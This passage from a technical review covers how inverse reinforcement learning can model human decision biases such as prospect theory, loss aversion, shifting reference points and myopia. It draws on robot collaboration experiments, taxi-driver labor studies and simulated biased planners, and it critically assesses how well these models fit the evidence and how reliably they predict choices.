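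The weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing better). For losses, the calculation starts from the worst loss and works upwards. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a player rolls a die, receives the number in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. The following weights come from their median estimates.

| Number rolled | Payment | True probability | Decision weight |
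|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +$6 | 0.167 | 0.239 |
| 4 | +$4 | 0.167 | 0.097 |
| 2 | +$2 | 0.167 | 0.085 |
| 1 | −$1 | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| 3 | −$3 | 0.167 | 0.119 |
| 5 | −$5 | 0.167 | 0.231 |

People overweight the largest gain and the largest loss relative to their probabilities, and underweight the outcomes in between. The player would win 50 cents per roll on average, but the game's subjective value is −1.4, mainly because of loss aversion, so a typical person would refuse to play.

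### When people seek risk and when they avoid it

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates came from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and a range of certain amounts over three one-hour sessions. Their choices fell into a fourfold pattern:

| Probability of the gain or loss | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 78% of choices risk-seeking | 80% risk-averse |
| 50% or more | 88% risk-averse | 87% risk-seeking |

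The top row contains the lottery ticket and the insurance policy. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four tendencies, so the pattern does not come just from averaging cautious people with reckless ones.

The parameter values are less certain than the pattern. When students judged the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman say that estimating such a complex model is problematic and that their weighting formula is a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%. People may greatly overweight or ignore chances below 5%, and many of the accidents a robot has to avoid are in that range.

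### Thirty drivers at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a late fine. An autonomous car waiting to turn left across their path would need to predict whether they would stop or accelerate.

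The light turned red with a probability of either 5% or 95%. Participants learned only that it would turn red "with some probability", received the exact probability, or saw a record of other drivers, such as 19 red lights for 380 cars that had accelerated. They answered once with an eight-second limit and once without, which makes 12 combinations of probability, information and time limit.

In every condition, most people stopped. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of a ticket was 95%, but at 5% accelerating would have been better, since it would cost only $25 in tickets on average, less than the fine for being late. Overweighting of small probabilities could explain this. If making the light costs nothing, a person with the 1992 parameters would pay up to $41 for certain to avoid a 5% chance of a $500 ticket. Loss aversion doesn't affect this figure, because λ multiplies both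 the sure loss and the possible one.

Participants who knew only that the light would turn red "with some probability" could not tell that the chance was 5%, so stopping was not clearly a mistake in that condition. But most participants who knew the exact probability also stopped.

Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers and measured the KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares of people who stopped. They report its logarithm, so a lower number means a smaller error. The average was −5.7 for the model based on prospect theory, which they call risk-aware, and −3.3 for the noisily rational model. If these are natural logarithms, the noisily rational model's typical error was about 11 times as large. The models were similarly accurate when red was likely, so the risk-aware model's advantage came from the cases where people chose the worse option.

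In control questions where one option was much better on average, participants chose it 93% of the time. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a robot most needs a model of risk when the expected rewards are close. But "close" can cover a fairly wide range. Given a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of a larger prize, a person with the 1992 parameters would not switch to the gamble until the prize reached $176, when the gamble would be worth $141 on average.

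### Building a tower with a robot

In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower took more effort to build, never fell, and earned the person 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was therefore worth 21 points on average, one more than the stable one.

Fifty people first made this choice online. They saw the points for each tower and watched five videos of each kind being built. All five stable towers stood, but only one of the five unstable towers did. Most participants chose the stable tower. The log divergence was −8.7 for the risk-aware model and −1.3 for the noisily rational one. With natural logarithms, a model would score −1.3 by predicting a 50–50 split when about 85% of people chose the stable tower.

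Ten people from Stanford University then built towers with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with the robot using the noisily rational model and one with it using the risk-aware model. The order varied between participants. The noisily rational model predicted that people would build the unstable tower, but they built the stable one in 75% of trials. With that model, the robot therefore often reached for the cup that the person wanted and had to change its plan.

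People finished significantly faster with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89). Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues take as a sign of safety because interference forced the robot into longer movements. They report this difference as significant too, but its t-value of 2.24 is just below 2.26, the usual two-sided threshold for ten people. Participants rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient and showed a marginal preference for working with it. They also rated it higher on how enjoyable it was, how well it understood them and how well it predicted their choices, but these differences were not significant.

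These results show that a robot works better with people when it predicts their choices correctly. They provide little evidence about prospect theory itself, because a robot using the simple rule "people build the stable tower" would have reached for the same cups.

### Does the model predict or only fit?

For the choice of tower, the models have to match only one number, the share of people who choose the stable tower. The noisily rational model has one parameter and can produce any share up to 50%. The risk-aware model can match almost any share because η, ω and β all affect it. The online comparison therefore shows little beyond the fact that most people chose the tower with the lower average.

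Kwon and colleagues illustrated this flexibility with a simulation that kept the probability of a red light at 95% and varied the share of drivers who accelerated, from none to all. The risk-aware model fitted reckless drivers better than the noisily rational model did, and the two models fitted sensible drivers equally well. The risk-aware model is therefore useful for describing drivers, but because it can fit both kinds, a good fit to either is only weak evidence for the theory behind it.

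The significance tests for prediction accuracy are also weaker than they look. The test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameter values that the fitting algorithm drew, not the number of people. The test therefore seems to measure how reliably the algorithm found a good fit rather than whether other people would behave the same way.

Prospect theory's standard 1992 parameters even predict a preference for the unstable tower, whereas participants favored the stable one. With those parameters, the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, because the theory overweights the 20% chance of success. If people weighted probabilities correctly but kept the same curved values, the stable tower would be worth 14.0 and the unstable one 12.0, so ordinary expected utility would be enough to explain the result. Participants may also have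 cared about something the points left out, such as not seeing their tower collapse, in which case choosing the stable tower was not a mistake.

A maze experiment in Kwon and colleagues' appendix is a better test, because they fitted the models to one game and tested them on another. Seventeen people each had two minutes to find a route through a maze to one of two goals. The maze had two versions, with the same walls but different rewards. Players could see both and knew they had a 95% chance of being in one and a 5% chance of being in the other. The risk-aware model predicted their routes in the second game significantly better, using the parameters fitted to the first.

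Players also showed opposite attitudes to risk in the mazes. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose 0.9 plus a 5% chance of 0.1 more over 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10, although the second option is worth more on average, at about 1.1. At least ten people therefore made both choices, and the 1992 parameters predict both. A coherent risk measure whose envelope includes the true probabilities cannot explain the choice of a 5% chance of 25, since it never values a gamble above its average. Cumulative prospect theory can explain it because, as Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2022) note in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, it is not a coherent risk measure.

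A more recent study suggests that prospect theory may predict choices without describing how people make them. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, had 86 people choose between lotteries for real money in 20 problems, 16 of which researchers had used to develop prospect theory. Participants explained each choice in their own words, and a language model checked the explanations for 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the lottery with the better worst outcome. A model built from these reasons predicted new choices at least as well as cumulative prospect theory.

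The most common reasons included avoiding a loss and wanting a high chance of a good outcome, whatever its size. Someone who wants a high chance of a good outcome would build the stable tower, a choice that the 1992 parameters fail to predict. Fuławka and colleagues also found that reasons varied more between problems than between people. If so, the parameters a robot estimates from one kind of decision may be unreliable for another.

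### When the rewards are unknown

Kwon and colleagues gave their models the reward for each outcome, which an IRL learner does not have, and used the models to predict behaviour. They acknowledge the limitation that a robot must have the rewards and probabilities behind a person's decision.

Suppose the person in the first example is choosing between two outcomes, A and B, instead of sums of money. A is worth 100 to her and B is worth 130. She takes A for certain over an 80% chance of B in 79% of cases. A noisily rational learner that is given A's value and uses β = 0.1 infers that B is worth only 108, because it mistakes her distortion of the probability for a lower value of B. If it then had to choose for her between B and another outcome with a known value of 110, it would wrongly pick the other outcome, even though neither option involves risk.

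A learner with the right model could avoid this error, but it would also have to infer her parameters, and changing some of these can have the same effect as changing the reward. In a single-step choice, a reward of 100 with η = 0.88 has the same effect as a reward of 57.5 with η = 1. If the learner may rescale all rewards like this, it cannot work out from her choices which combination is right. Loss aversion causes the same problem, because a loss of 100 with the 1992 parameters has the same effect as a loss of 129.5 for someone with no curvature and no loss aversion.

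The difference matters when a machine has to act for her. Suppose it can get her either $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $128. The gamble is better on average if her rewards are the dollar amounts, by 102.4 to 100, but the certain $100 is better if her rewards are the curved values, by 57.5 to 57.2. Choosing the certain $100 may well be right, since people can have good reasons to value a second $100 less than the first.

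The learner needs a further assumption to choose between such explanations. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of fixing the reward of one reference action in each state, but that would not be enough to determine the curve. The learner could instead assume that reward is a weighted sum of things it can measure, such as minutes saved. Two minutes would then be worth twice as much as one, so any departure from this in the person's choices would reveal the curve.

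Probability weighting is easier to separate from the reward, because the learner can observe choices with different known probabilities. Suppose a person is indifferent between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $176. She may have the 1992 parameters, or she may weight probabilities correctly and have a much lower exponent, about 0.39. Offering her a 5% chance of a larger prize instead would distinguish these cases. With the 1992 parameters, she would give up the certain $100 if the prize were about $1,000. With the lower exponent and no weighting, the prize would have to be about $200,000.

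Even then, the estimates depend on which formulas the modeller chooses. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, fitted 256 combinations of value curve, weighting function and choice rule to experimental data and found that the components interacted significantly, so a value curve that fits well with one weighting function may fit badly with another.

When a decision has several steps, the distortion could apply to each reward, to the total, or to the difference between what a person expected and what she got. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to this difference in a model of people doing a sequential investment task. The model fitted people's choices significantly better than a risk-neutral one, and its fitted parameters were consistent with prospect theory. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive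 Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that infers the parameters of such a model from behaviour. They had to alter prospect theory's value curve slightly because it becomes infinitely steep at the reference point, which slows the learning algorithm. They demonstrated the method on a grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's prices and travel times.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that had to infer rewards and prospect-theory parameters together. Simulated users compared pairs of actions by a robot moving among pedestrians. Each action had 50 simulated outcomes, and the reward was a weighted sum of five features, including progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Some users judged actions by their expected reward, while others used the 1992 prospect-theory parameters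 or a more extreme version with λ = 3.

When users followed prospect theory, the learner that modelled it chose substantially better actions in new scenes than a simpler learner that assumed they judged by expected reward. The simpler learner's regret stayed higher even with more data. But it did better when users did judge by expected reward, because the other learner had to estimate parameters it didn't need. So a designer has to know something about the users before choosing a learner.

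Tung and colleagues call their results preliminary and have not yet tested the method on people. They measured regret by comparing the learner's chosen action with the one the user's own model would choose. Low regret shows that the learner can predict the user's choices, but the learner could do so with the wrong reward weights if errors in its other parameters offset them.

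## Loss aversion and reference points: why the inferred reward changes with context

In the examples so far, the reference point was always zero, so every payment counted as a gain and every charge as a loss. Real reference points can change with a person's expectations. An employee who was counting on a $500 bonus may feel a $300 bonus as a loss. If she expects nothing the next year, the same $300 feels like a gain. A reward function that depends only on the outcome assigns the $300 a single value, so it can't fit her reactions in both years.

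### One bet, two descriptions

Suppose a person takes gains at face value and counts losses at λ = 2.25 times face value. She has just received $100, and someone offers her a bet with equal chances of winning $150 and losing $100. The bet is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5 to her, so she refuses.

Now suppose she has not yet received the $100. She can take it for certain or bet on an even chance of $250 or nothing. The final amounts are the same as before, but she now sees only gains. The bet is worth 125 to her and the certain payment is worth 100, so she takes the bet.

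| | $100 already hers | $100 still on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Final amount if she bets | $250 or $0 | $250 or $0 |
| Final amount if she doesn't | $100 | $100 |
| Value of the bet to her | −37.5 | 125 |
| Value of not betting | 0 | 100 |
| Share of bets accepted at β = 0.05 | 13% | 78% |

A learner that records only final amounts treats every example as the same choice. If the two descriptions are equally common, she accepts 46% of the bets, and a noise-only learner with β = 0.05 infers that the bet is worth 3.6 less to her than the certain $100. This is close to indifference, although the bet pays $25 more on average. Training on the first description alone would give −37.5, and training on the second alone would give +25. The pooled estimate favors the bet only if at least 57% of the examples use the second description. A designer can therefore reverse the inferred preference by accident,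 by collecting more examples of one description, even though the person has not changed.

A learner that also records the description can easily tell the two patterns apart. After ten choices of each kind, the data would typically favour the reference-dependent model over the best outcome-only model by about 95 to 1.

That doesn't settle whether a machine should take the bet for her. Refusing protects her if losing $100 would really hurt her 2.25 times as much as winning $100 would please her, but it costs her $25 on average if the feeling would be gone by the evening.

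Kahneman and Tversky found a reversal of this sort in their 1979 study. Some participants imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000; 84% took the certain 500. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000; 69% gambled. Both problems offer 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The reversal comes from the curve of the value function, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. Loss aversion alone would not produce it, because each problem involves only gains or only losses.

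### Expectations as the reference point

A learner could treat the reference point as part of the person's situation, but then it has to know where the reference point is. One candidate is whatever the person expected to happen, as in the model that Shen and colleagues applied to their investment task. It is a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience. After every step, Q-learning calculates a surprise,

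δ = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which compares what the action led to with what the learner had expected of it. Ordinary Q-learning then moves its estimate Q(s, a) by a small fraction of δ. In the risk-sensitive version, the surprise first passes through a value curve like that of prospect theory, so a bad surprise can move the estimate further than an equally good one.

With λ = 2.25, a person who expects 100 from the same bet on $250 or nothing gets a surprise of +150 if she wins and −100 if she loses, and the loss counts as −225. The average is −37.5, so her estimate falls until it settles at 76.9, where good and bad surprises balance. She therefore prefers the certain $100.

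When the bet is to win $150 or lose $100, her estimate settles at −23.1, so she prefers to keep what she has. The two estimates differ by exactly 100, as do the two alternatives to betting, so with β = 0.05 she accepts 24% of the bets under either description. The model produces loss aversion, but it cannot reproduce a change from 13% to 78%, because her expectations adjust to the description and cancel its effect.

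Shen and colleagues gave 30 young adults an investment task that partly tested where the reference point lies. Participants played stockbrokers who invested 0 to 3 euros at each of three steps, over 80 rounds. Investing 2 or 3 euros each time led to a path with an average return of 90 per round, while investing 0 or 1 led to an average loss of 9.75. Seventeen people mainly took the profitable path, six the losing one, and seven had no clear preference.

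The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with two models that had a value curve. One applied the curve to the payments, with zero as the reference point, and the other applied it to the surprises. They scored the models by the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Relative to ordinary Q-learning, the score improved by 23 with the curve on payments and by 500 with the curve on surprises. This is good evidence that expectations mattered in the task. However, the researchers fitted and scored the models on the same choices, so the result does not show how well the best-scoring model would predict new choices.

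### Inferring the value curve from behaviour

Ratliff and Mazumdar's inverse method uses this form of Q-learning as the planner. It takes the rewards as given and estimates the value curve's four parameters, a multiplier and an exponent for gains and the same for losses. The ratio of the two multipliers serves as λ.

The learner starts from a guess at the parameters and calculates the Q-values of a person with that curve. The noisily rational rule then gives the probability of each observed action. Improving the guess requires calculating how these probabilities change when a parameter changes slightly. This is difficult because the Q-values have no explicit formula and are found by repeating the update until it settles. Ratliff and Mazumdar proved that, under certain conditions on the curve, the rate of change of the Q-values satisfies an equation much like the Bellman equation, which can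 be solved by the same kind of repetition. The learner moves the parameters in the direction that makes the observed actions more likely and repeats the process until the improvement is negligible. It can get stuck at a poor solution, so in their first experiment Ratliff and Mazumdar started it from five random guesses and kept the best result.

That experiment used a grid in which some squares gave small rewards or penalties and others ended the run with a reward of either +1 or −1. A move went in the intended direction 93% of the time. The simulated agents ranged from one that sought risk to pursue gains to one that weighted losses five times as heavily as gains. From 1,000 runs per agent, the learner recovered behaviour very close to the original. With prospect theory's curve and its smoothed variant, the average error was between 1.0 and 4.7 percentage points. Error here means the largest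 difference between the probabilities that the true and inferred policies gave to any set of actions. It fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data.

They then tested a learner that assumed an exponential curve, which bends the same way for gains and losses, on an agent that used prospect theory's curve with losses weighted twice as heavily as gains. The average error was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a learner with the right curve. The learner with the wrong curve still identified the agent's most likely route, so checking only the route would not have revealed that it couldn't represent the agent's attitude to losses.

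In the second experiment, simulated passengers in Washington, D.C. decided every few minutes whether to take a ride or wait for a lower price. The fare multiplier could be 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2. The inferred policies were again close to the true ones, with average errors of about one percentage point. The more loss-averse a passenger was, the more likely she was to take the ride at once, because waiting carried a penalty and her satisfaction with the ride fell over time. A learner that ignored loss aversion could wrongly infer that she was indifferent to the price.

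The experiments used only simulated people, and the learner knew their rewards, discount factor and β, so it did not have to separate a distorted view of a reward from the reward itself. Singh and colleagues object that the designer must choose the risk measure and the form of the value function in advance, and that both are hard to get right for a new application. They also point out that the learner must re-solve the person's whole planning problem for every new guess, which is slow when there are many possible situations. Ratliff and Mazumdar concede that a real person's value function will very likely differ from any model a designer could choose. One advantage of the method is that its few parameters give results people can interpret, such as a ratio of 2 between losses and gains.

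### Taxi drivers and daily targets

Economists have argued for almost 30 years about reference points among New York taxi drivers. Most drivers lease a cab for a shift, keep the fares and stop when they like. Hourly earnings vary from day to day, so a driver who wants to earn as much as possible for her effort should work longer on busy days and go home early on slow ones.

*Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) found that drivers tended to work fewer hours when hourly earnings were higher. The effect was statistically significant in two of the three samples. Among inexperienced drivers, a 1% rise in hourly earnings went with a fall in hours of about 1% on average. A driver who aims for a fixed sum each day would behave this way. With a target of $160, she works 10 hours at $16 an hour and 6.4 hours at $25 an hour. If she spread the same 16.4 hours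 evenly over the two days, she would earn about $16 more.

Such a driver is loss-averse around her target. Each dollar matters more to her below the target than above it, so she keeps driving on a slow day and stops once she reaches it.

Farber (2005), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, studied 584 shifts by a different set of 21 drivers and examined what predicted whether a driver would stop after each trip. After controlling for differences between drivers and for conditions such as the time of day, he found that the hours a driver had worked predicted stopping, but the money she had earned did not. In a 2008 follow-up, he found that drivers did become more likely to stop on reaching an estimated income target, but the estimated target varied so much from shift to shift that it was of little use for prediction.

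*New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (Crawford and Meng, 2011) reanalysed Farber's data using Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 theory, in which the reference point is what a person rationally expects. A driver who knows that Fridays are busy has a higher earnings target on Fridays, so she works as long as the standard theory predicts. Only unexpected earnings make her stop early. Crawford and Meng also gave drivers a target for hours and treated working beyond it as a loss. They estimated both targets from each driver's average earnings and hours on earlier shifts on the same day of the week, rather than inferring them from the behaviour they wanted to explain.

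They split the shifts by whether first-hour earnings were above or below expectations. After a good first hour, a driver should reach the income target before the hours target, and after a bad one the order should be reversed. With full controls, hours worked significantly affected the decision to stop only after a good start, and income only after a bad one. This pattern is expected if drivers tend to stop at the second target they reach.

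The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the pattern of statistically significant results suggests. An extra $100 raised the probability of stopping after a trip by nearly the same amount whether the driver had a good start (3.5 percentage points) or a bad one (3.7). Only the effect of hours clearly changed, from 2.8 points per hour after a good start to 0.5 after a bad one. In a separate test, the probability of stopping rose by 15.5 points when a driver passed the hours target and by 5.6 when she passed the income target.

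*Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) covers every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the higher earnings. Drivers differed a lot, but few worked substantially less when earnings rose. New drivers who responded least to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to take advantage of busy days. Only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings was unexpected, so even drivers whose targets were based on their expectations would usually have behaved as the standard theory predicts.

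This is strong evidence against fixed daily targets as a general account of taxi drivers. It is less decisive against Crawford and Meng, because Farber related daily hours to average hourly earnings and left the decision to stop after each trip for later work. Thakral and Tô (2021) studied that decision in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*. They found that drivers became more likely to stop after earning more, and that recent earnings had a much stronger effect than earnings from early in the shift. Their explanation is that the target gradually adjusts during the day, so a driver who has a good morning has come to expect that money by the afternoon. A learner that assumes a fixed target for each shift would miss this adjustment, even if it estimated the starting target correctly.

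### What an hour off is worth

The dispute matters for IRL because each side infers a different value of leisure from the same shifts. The driver with the $160 target stops after 10 hours at $16 an hour and after 6.4 hours at $25 an hour. A learner whose model doesn't include targets assumes that she stops when another hour's fares no longer make up for the lost free time. It infers that an hour off is worth $16 to her after 10 hours of work but $25 after only 6.4, which would mean that she values leisure less as she gets more tired. The learner could avoid this odd conclusion only by treating one of the days as noise or by assuming that driving is more unpleasant on busy days.

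With a target and λ = 2.25, a constant value of leisure explains both days. Suppose an hour off is worth $30 to her, measured in dollars above the target. On the slow day, an hour's fares count as 2.25 × 16 = $36 until she reaches the target and $16 afterwards, so she works up to the target and stops. On the busy day, the figures are about $56 and $25, and she again stops at the target. Any value between $25 and $36 would fit. The standard learner's two estimates are therefore below this range or at the very bottom of it. Measured in dollars below the target, however, the same hour off is worth only 30/2.25, or about $13. A machine that has to trade her time against her income must determine whether to value her time in dollars above or below the target.

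Crawford and Meng found the same effect in real data. They fitted one model with targets and one without, and in both the disutility of working another hour rises with the hours already worked. The figures below are derived from their baseline estimates.

| Hours already worked | Cost of another hour, no targets | Cost of another hour, with targets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4.80 | $8.00 |
| 8 | $13.40 | $12.10 |
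| 12 | $24.60 | $15.40 |

The two models roughly agree about a normal shift of eight hours. Without targets, the learner has to fit the fact that drivers rarely work much longer by making long shifts very tiring. With targets, much of the reluctance comes from passing the hours target. For a driver who has passed both targets, loss aversion multiplies the hour's $15.40 cost by about 2.3, so she acts as if it cost her about $36.

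The two models would also lead to different schedules. At $25.30 an hour, which is near the top of the range in the data, the model without targets predicts a shift of 12.2 hours and the model with targets predicts 7.8. A scheduling program based on the model without targets would offer drivers long shifts on the busiest days, when the model with targets predicts they would rather stop earlier.

A belief in targets can also mislead a learner in the other direction. According to a summary of Farber's results by the blog Decision Science News, taxi drivers drove less in the rain because it was less pleasant. They earned no more per hour when it rained, so they would not have reached an income target any earlier. A learner that attributed their early stops to targets would miss their dislike of driving in the rain.

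### How large and how stable is loss aversion?

Drivers' targets matter only if losses weigh more than gains, and psychologists disagree about how widely this holds. Much of the classic evidence comes from experiments on ownership. Crawford (2012), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes one in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave mugs to a random half of a class, then asked the owners for a selling price and the others for a buying price. Owners typically wanted about twice as much as the others would pay. The usual explanation is that owners see giving up a mug as a loss, which weighs more than the gain of getting one.

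Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that the evidence does not show losses generally have more impact than gains. People may simply tend to leave things as they are, which would explain both why an owner keeps her mug and why a buyer keeps his money.

The bet from the start of this section shows how hard the two explanations can be to separate. Suppose the person has no loss aversion but attaches a bonus of 62.5 to keeping the $100 she already has. The bet's average advantage of 25 then becomes −37.5, the same as with λ = 2.25. When the $100 is still on offer, neither option leaves things as they are, so the bonus disappears and the bet is worth 25 more than the certain payment. She again accepts the bet 13% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second. Doubling the stakes would reveal the difference. A bet to win $300 or lose $200 is worth −75 to her under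 loss aversion, so she accepts it 2% of the time, but −12.5 with a fixed bonus for doing nothing, so she accepts it 35% of the time.

It is also unclear whether λ is a property of the person. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2015) asked people to accept or reject 50–50 bets and varied the range of amounts they saw. When possible gains went up to $40 and losses only to $20, people appeared loss-averse. With equal ranges they appeared roughly neutral, and when losses had the wider range, gains seemed to weigh more than losses. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people judge an amount by its rank among others they have seen. When losses stop at $20 and gains go up to $40, a $15 loss seems larger than a $15 gain because it ranks higher among the losses than the gain does among the gains.

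André and de Langhe (2021) replied that each group had judged a different set of bets, which can change the estimate of λ even if people's attitudes stay the same. When they compared only the bets that all groups had seen, the pattern disappeared. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart answered that the range does affect which bets people accept, and concluded that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion. That conclusion is almost as much of a problem for a learner as the original claim, because the learner can estimate λ only from such choices.

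Large datasets support prospect theory. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched the original for 94% of the items, although some effects were smaller. This supports the idea that people judge outcomes as gains and losses, but the original choices were not designed to measure λ, the weight people give losses relative to gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) examined λ in a meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles. The average was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10, so the average person in these studies was clearly loss-averse, though a little less than Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 suggests. The narrow interval describes the mean across studies, and λ varies much more between individuals and situations.

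### What happens if the learner fixes λ

An error in λ causes an error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person is offered a bet with even odds of winning an object or losing $100, and she accepts it half the time. The object must then be worth $100λ to her. A learner with λ fixed at 2.25 infers a value of $225. If her own λ is 1.5, the true value is $150, and a machine that paid $200 to get the object for her would leave her worse off. Observing more choices of the same kind would not correct the error.

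A learner can't safely take a single value of λ from another study, even one of the same task. Crawford and Meng could estimate only a combination of λ and the weight that drivers give to gains and losses as such. Interpreted as a loss-aversion factor, this combination was 1.51 for income in their baseline model, but it ranged from 1.11 to 3.01 as they changed their assumptions about what drivers expected and whether drivers had an hours target. A learner that took λ from one version of the model and expectations from another would be using a λ that was estimated under different expectations.

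The learner could instead start with a range of plausible values for λ and estimate it along with the reward. It would need choices that let it tell the two apart. If the person sees every outcome as a gain, λ has no effect, so such choices can reveal the rewards. Once the learner knows the rewards, choices that mix gains and losses can reveal λ. In the opening example, the learner would get the value of the bet from the second description and the loss aversion from the first.

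This assumes that the person accepts the reference point the description suggests. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, her reference point is what she expects. If she already expects to win something, getting nothing feels like a loss under the second description too, and λ affects both sets of choices.

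## Short-sighted planning and other biases compared in simulation

The studies described so far each examined one or two biases in a different task, such as one involving a restaurant map, a spacecraft or a yellow light. These tasks differ too much for their results to show which bias distorts the inferred reward most, or whether a rough model of a bias is better than none. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore compared eight altered planners on the same simulated problems, changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time.

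To find the best policy, a rational planner can start by giving every state a value of 0 and then repeat the update

V_new(s) = max Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′)]

until the values stop changing. Here V(s) is the value of the best action in state s. A bias can enter the formula through the transition probabilities T, the reward R, the discount factor γ or the maximum. Because Chan and colleagues left the other parts alone, they could trace a change in behaviour to a single cause.

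### Two forms of myopia

A short-sighted person may use too low a discount factor γ, so later rewards shrink too fast. Or she may look only a fixed number of moves ahead, h, which amounts to stopping the update after h rounds. She ignores any later rewards and plans again after each move.

Suppose a reward of 1 is three moves away and a reward of 4 is seven moves away in another direction. With γ = 0.95, the near reward is worth 0.95³ = 0.86 and the far one 4 × 0.95⁷ = 2.79, so a rational person goes for the far one. With γ = 0.5, the values are 0.125 and 0.031, and she goes for the near one. A person with γ = 0.95 who looks only four moves ahead also goes for the near one, because the far reward doesn't enter her plan.

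The two forms of myopia can also lead to different choices. If the far reward were 100 instead of 4, it would be worth 0.78 to the person with γ = 0.5, so she would walk towards it. The person who looks four moves ahead would still ignore it. If both instead stood four moves from the far reward of 4 and one move from the near reward, the person who looks four moves ahead would go for the far one, worth 3.26 to her against 0.95 for the near one. The person with γ = 0.5 would take the near one, worth 0.5 to her against 0.25 for the far one. A person with a fixed look-ahead can therefore change her mind when a reward comes into view, which a low γ alone cannot cause.

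### What a noise-only learner infers from a short-sighted walk

Chan and colleagues illustrate the resulting error on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Falling into a hole loses 10 points, and each reward is worth between 0 and 4. A person who looks at most four moves ahead goes toward the bottom reward because it is the only one she can see. A noisily rational person would take this path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a learner that assumes only random noise infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller.

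The simpler example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the learner is given the near reward, 1, and starts with equal probabilities for far rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its model of the person uses β = 10 and γ = 0.95. After the person takes the near route once, the learner assigns a 54% probability to a far reward of 0 and 45% to a far reward of 1. Its probability for the true value, 4, falls from 20% to about two in a billion.

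A learner that knows she looks four moves ahead learns nothing from her route, because she would have taken it whatever the far reward was worth. It therefore keeps all five probabilities at 20% instead of becoming confident in a wrong answer.

### Six other altered planners

The other planners change different parts of the update:

| Planner | Change to the update | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum becomes an average weighted by exp(βQ) | She usually picks better actions but sometimes slips |
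| Illusion of control | T becomes proportional to Tⁿ | With n above 1, she treats likely results as nearly certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | T becomes proportional to T × exp(m(R + γV)) | With m above 0, good results seem likelier than they are; with m below 0, bad ones do |
| Prospect bias | R becomes ln(1 + R) for gains and −λ ln(1 + \|R\|) for losses | Large amounts matter less than proportionally, and losses weigh more than gains |
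| Caring only about the peak | R + γV becomes max(R, (1 − x)R + xV) | With x near 1, she values the best single moment instead of the total |
| Hyperbolic discounting | R + γV becomes (R + V) / (1 + kV) | Value falls steeply at first and gently later |

On the ice, for example, an illusion of control with n = 2 would raise the apparent chance of moving in the intended direction from 80% to 97%, if slips to either side are equally likely.

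Some of these planners are simpler than psychological accounts of the same biases. The prospect planner has no probability weighting. The hyperbolic planner reproduces the curve 1/(1 + kd) for a reward of 1 that is d steps away, but it doesn't reproduce the Naive walker's change of mind in the restaurant experiment. It values a reward r at distance d at 1/(1/r + kd). If a donut is worth 20 and a meal two steps further on is worth 30, the meal is better at every distance when k is below 1/120, and the donut is better at every distance when k is above 1/120. Because the preference doesn't change with distance, the comparison tests a hyperbolic curve but not temptation.

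### When inference is worse than no inference

For the main comparison, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random problems with ten states each and gave the learner 64 possible reward functions. These problems are small enough for exact Bayesian inference, so approximations could not have caused the learner's errors.

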